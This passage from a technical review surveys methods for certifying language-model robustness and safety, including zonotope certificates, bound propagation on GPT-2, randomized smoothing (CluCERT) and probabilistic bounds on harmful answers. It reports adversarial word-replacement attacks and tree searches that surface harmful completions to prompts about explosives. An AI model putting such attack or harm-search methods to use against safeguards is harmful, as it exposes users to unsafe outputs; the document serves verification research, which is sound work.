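On current evidence, the critics are right about ordinarily trained large models and broad definitions of harm. Their objections are weaker when a small, certifiable component makes the final decision. If a payment goes through only when a small classifier approves it, a certificate for that classifier doesn't require bounds for the language model. The certificate still covers only the stated perturbation set, and it is useful only if the classifier classifies the original request correctly.

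## Guarantees obtained so far for language models

Several papers offer guarantees for language models. These guarantees differ in which inputs they cover, whether they are certain or statistical, whether they apply to the original model or a modified one, and how large that model is. No published method appears to give a certain guarantee for a large, unmodified model over a useful set of altered prompts.

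### Fairness and toxicity classifiers

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, used zonotopes to certify two kinds of text classifier. One takes a US census record rewritten as sentences and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other detects toxic comments. Both are custom transformers that output a label, so the certificates don't cover generated text.

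The salary prediction should stay the same when one gendered word replaces another. To make this easier to prove, Chen and colleagues first train the word embeddings so that pairs such as "king" and "queen" lie close together. For two words at distance $d$, the training loss is $\alpha d$ if they are related and $\max(0, m - d)$ if they are not. This pulls related words together and pushes unrelated words away from each other until they are at least $m$ apart. The embeddings then stay fixed while the rest of the classifier trains.

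For each sentence, the verifier computes the certified radius in the $\ell_\infty$ norm with every word perturbed at once. The sentence counts as certified if this radius is large enough to include the alternative words. For gender, the alternative words are the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female", and the required radius was only 0.0003.

| Task | Blocks | Test accuracy | Sentences certified |
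|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Salary | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxicity | 3 | 95% | 50% |

Each certified share is a percentage of 50 sentences, so 90% means 45 sentences. For the salary task, the paper describes these sentences in one place as held out and in another as part of the training set. The shares may therefore be a poor estimate for new sentences.

The eight-block model's high score is largely due to its embeddings, which place related words close together. This is a legitimate way to build a robust classifier, but the result doesn't show whether an ordinary language model treats men and women alike. The certificate also covers only the listed words, so a classifier that ignored gendered words entirely would pass the test even if it relied on occupation or other details that correlate with gender.

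The ten-block model's low score could come from looser bounds or from a less fair model, and Chen and colleagues count both as failures. Enumeration could help separate these causes. If a sentence contains one gendered word with 50 alternatives, checking them all takes only 51 runs of the model.

Another weakness of the toxicity certificates is that the neighbours of toxic words include fragments such as "ore" and "ker", which aren't toxic by themselves. The certificates also usually don't cover disguised spellings of swear words, although Chen and colleagues suggest that they do. A tokenizer usually splits an unfamiliar spelling into several fragments, which changes the input's length, and a ball around the original word's vector doesn't cover changes in length.

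The salary models have more layers than the six-layer encoders that Liu and colleagues certified, but the required radius was very small. Chen and colleagues left out BERT because they considered it intractable to verify.

### Bounds for GPT-2

In 2026, researchers applied bound propagation and related methods to GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* presents its next-token tests on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) as the first reported end-to-end verification at that scale. The paper calls these results sound, but they rely on sampled error estimates, as do its BERT-tiny results. The next-token tests multiply these estimates by two as a safety margin. A search for counterexamples on 50 GPT-2 inputs at three radii found none.

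The paper's strict results concern attention in the first layer. Like DeepT, the method uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. For example, if three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4], the second can be at most 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the first exceeds it by at least 0.2. The ranges alone would allow these two weights to be equal.

The method can also certify several heads together by proving that each keeps its most-attended token on the same prompt. The two heads associated with repeated tokens passed together on one of 60 prompts at a radius of 0.0005. When tested alone, one of them passed on every prompt and the other on only one. A different pair passed on all 60 prompts at radii up to 0.001 and on 54 at 0.002.

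Ataei also gives strict bounds for individual heads of GPT-2 small. The numerical solver may stop before it finds the best answer, so Ataei solves the dual problem, in which every permitted solution gives a valid upper bound. Stopping early can therefore loosen the bound but not invalidate it. The method also adds an allowance for rounding.

GPT-2 adds each head's output to the token's vector, so a bound on that output limits the head's direct contribution to a difference between two token scores, as long as the scale of the final layer normalization stays fixed. The bound doesn't limit the head's effects through later layers.

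### Blockwise certificates for extracted copies

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) covers larger models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion). Its certificates record how closely an extracted copy of a transformer block matches the original on a few stored prompts. They don't show that a prediction stays the same when the prompt changes, so they aren't robustness certificates.

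In these experiments, the extraction copies the original weights into a separate program, so any difference in output comes from how the two programs do the arithmetic. A block typically passes if the copy's output is within about 0.01 of the original for at least 94% of tokens and the model's loss passes a similar test. The certificate stores these measurements with digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the files are the same.

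The main GPT-2 test used two prompts. The TinyLlama tests used four short prompts (90 tokens in total) and ten more varied ones (251 tokens). Andric extracted three blocks from Llama-3.2-3B. A complete copy of TinyLlama had almost exactly the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) as the original. This confirms that the copying works, but gives little information about other prompts.

Andric also proves a theorem that combines the errors of separate blocks. Suppose the copy of block $i$ differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every input, and block $j$ enlarges a difference in its input by at most a factor of $L_j$. For a model with $K$ blocks, the original output $F(x)$ and the copy's output $\hat F(x)$ then satisfy

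$$\lVert \hat F(x) - F(x) \rVert \le \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{K-1} L_j.$$

The proof assistant Lean checks the theorem, but a real model may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes error limits that hold for every input, and Andric measures the errors only on the stored prompts.

The values of $L_j$ also make the bound useless in practice. For five TinyLlama blocks, they range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 blocks had the smallest of these values, the bound would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to more than 10<sup>106</sup>. The largest difference Andric measured in the whole model was 2.13.

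In practice, the amplification can be much smaller. In another experiment, Andric scaled the feed-forward part of one TinyLlama block to a third of its usual strength. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final hidden state by up to 42.23, so the difference grew about tenfold over the remaining six blocks. A factor of 160,000 for each of those blocks would allow it to grow by a factor of about 10<sup>31</sup>.

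### How randomized smoothing works for text

Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over the model's answers to randomly altered versions of a text. A basic version works as follows:

1. Choose a few word positions at random and hide the words at all the others.
2. Leave the gaps empty, or fill them using only the words that remain, and ask the model for a label.
3. Repeat this many times and count the labels.
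4. Use the counts to compute a confidence interval for each label's probability.
5. Find the largest number of words that an attacker could replace without letting another label win.

The last step relies on a simple calculation. Suppose a text has $n$ words, an attacker replaces $d$ of them, and each random version keeps $s$. If a version keeps none of the replaced words, the original and the attacked text give the same version and therefore the same label. The probability that it keeps at least one replaced word is

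$$\Delta_d = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The attack can therefore change each label's probability by at most $\Delta_d$.

For a ten-word text with two words kept in each version, $\Delta_d$ is 0.20 for one replacement, 0.38 for two and 0.53 for three. If there are only two labels and the model labels at least 85% of the versions "positive", then "positive" still has at least 65% of the vote after one replacement. After two, the lower bound is 47%, which is less than half, so the method can certify only one replacement.

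This argument doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so it works equally well for an LSTM, an encoder or a causal decoder, and depth doesn't make the guarantee looser. The test requires only the model's answers, not its weights. Rounding inside the model doesn't invalidate the guarantee, as long as the same text always produces the same answer.

However, as with SAFER, the guarantee is statistical and covers only the majority vote, so the certified system has to run the model many times for each input.

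This version doesn't cover insertions or deletions, though *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* do. It also needs answers that a program can sort into groups. Labels and final numbers are easy to sort, but essays and advice are much harder because two acceptable answers may have few words in common.

### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) applied smoothing to GPT-3.5 through its API. The perturbation set contains every text that differs from the input in at most a given number of words.

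CluCERT changes the basic procedure in three ways. A language model first ranks the words by importance, and the program removes the less important ones. The program then replaces hidden words with synonyms, mainly from the lexical database WordNet. Finally, it groups the altered texts by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group.

Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 examples from each of SST-2 (the film reviews used to test ARC), AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). They generated 1,000 altered versions of each example and used 95% confidence intervals. The table gives the average certified radius, measured here in words. RanMASK leaves hidden words masked, while SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill them in.

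| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Grouping the texts also raised certified accuracy across different numbers of replaced words. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the radii divided by their mean, at least $1/(1+c^2)$ of the examples must have a radius of at least one word. For CluCERT, this share is at least about 50% on SST-2, 62% on AG News and 47% on GSM8K.

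With 1,000 versions per example, testing one dataset requires two million altered texts. Wang and colleagues estimate that CluCERT processes an input about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mostly because it takes synonyms from a list instead of generating them with a language model.

CluCERT's guarantee is weaker than the basic argument implies. Its formula multiplies $\Delta_d$ by a factor γ, the chance that keeping a replaced word changes the label. A strict guarantee needs the worst value of γ over all possible attacks, but Wang and colleagues use the winning label's probability on the original text, which requires assuming independence. In the ten-word example, this lowers the allowance for two replacements from 0.38 to 0.32, which raises the lower bound on the vote to 53% and the certified radius from one word to two.

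The proof also relies on the program filling each gap using only the words it kept, but a synonym depends on the hidden word as well. If an attacker changes "flights" to "meals", the available synonyms change, so the original and attacked texts may give different versions even when both words are hidden.

The proof also leaves out the grouping step. Wang and colleagues show that the formula gives a larger radius if grouping favours the winning label, but they don't show that the formula remains valid after some votes have been removed. The radius is also the number of changes to the shortened text, not the full text. One change to the full text could alter several words in the shortened version by affecting which words the language model identifies as important.

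CluCERT's radii are therefore better read as estimates than as proven limits. Even if all the assumptions held, up to 100 in 2,000 certificates could be wrong on average at 95% confidence.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Vicuna, an open language model, with TextBugger, which misspells or replaces words. On SST-2, the attack succeeded in 41.3% of cases with CluCERT and 52.3% with RanMASK. These results are consistent with the certificates, because TextBugger can change more words than the certificates cover. They show that a system robust to one or two replacements can still be vulnerable to many attacks.

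### The probability of a harmful answer

Nazeri and colleagues consider a single prompt and bound the probability that the model gives a harmful answer when it samples its tokens. In the earlier notation, they want bounds on

$$p(x) = \Pr[\, y \in \Lambda \mid x \,],$$

where Λ is the set of harmful answers.

Sampling gives a statistical upper bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. If none of $n$ sampled answers is harmful, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Nazeri and colleagues use is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$. Twelve harmless answers give a bound of 0.26. A bound of one in a million would require about 3.7 million answers, all harmless.

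Sampling rarely gives a useful lower bound when harmful answers are uncommon, because the sample may contain none. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search the tree of possible answers. Suppose the model starts with an unusual word with probability 0.001 and then continues with a harmful phrase with probability 0.4. The total probability of harm is then at least 0.0004. Exploring other branches can only raise this bound, so the search can stop at any time and the bound will still be sound.

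To guide its search, the program averages the model's internal vectors for 64 harmful answers and for 64 harmless ones, and uses the difference as a direction associated with harm. It then explores partial answers that are fairly likely and whose vectors point in that direction. A poor direction makes the search less effective but can't make the lower bound false, because the probabilities come directly from the model.

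In one test, this search found that an unlikely first token consistently led to harmful answers. Ordinary sampling would seldom have found it.

The tests used Phi-4 and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor. The next table shows two results from requests for the ingredients of an explosive. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens, and the model chose from the ten most likely tokens at every step.

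| Model | Lower bound from search | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.052 |

The prompts had different wording, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. For Llama, the upper bound is about 120,000 times the lower one, and the true probability could be anywhere in between. The lower bound could prove that the model exceeds a limit of one harmful answer in ten million, but not that it stays within such a limit.

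These results also depend on the sampling settings. Lowering the temperature from the table's 1.0 to 0.2, which makes likely tokens even more likely, reduced Llama's lower bound to 3.8 × 10<sup>−19</sup>.

The guarantees also depend on how harm is defined. In most of the reported tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list. For a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the flagged answers included some that warned against doing so before naming a general networking tool. The bound is correct for the word list, but the list is a crude measure of harm.

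*BEAVER* computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of a forbidden answer, and both hold with certainty. It found up to 7.6 times as many prompts for which this probability exceeded a chosen threshold as a sampling-based verifier with the same budget.

Guarantees for a single prompt differ from robustness over a perturbation set $P$, which would require an upper bound on

$$\max_{x \in P} p(x).$$

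An upper bound for one prompt doesn't bound the value for a reworded version. A lower bound for one prompt is also a lower bound on the maximum over any set that contains it, because the maximum is at least as large as the value for each member. The search can therefore disprove a safety claim about a whole set of prompts but can't prove one.

Checking every prompt separately is feasible only for very small perturbation sets. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend their method to distributions of prompts, but a bound on the average probability of harm would still allow a few prompts to be very dangerous.

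### The guarantees compared

In the table, the guarantees for the largest models cover a single prompt, a few stored prompts or a vote over altered texts.

| Work | Inputs covered | Certain or statistical | Original or modified model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Balls around all word embeddings, large enough to contain listed terms | Certain | Custom classifier with specially trained embeddings | 10 blocks |
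| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | Small balls around all token embeddings | Certain for first-layer attention; sampled error estimates for deeper results | Original | GPT-2 small for next tokens; GPT-2 medium for attention |
| Ataei | Balls around the normalized vectors that one head reads | Certain | Single heads of the original | GPT-2 small |
| Andric | A few stored prompts, without alterations | Measured on those prompts | Closeness of a copy to the original | Llama-3.2-3B, three blocks |
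| Wang and colleagues | Limited word replacements in a shortened text | Statistical, with unproven approximations | Majority vote over altered texts | GPT-3.5 |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | Certain lower bound, statistical upper bound | Original, with fixed sampling settings | Phi-4 |
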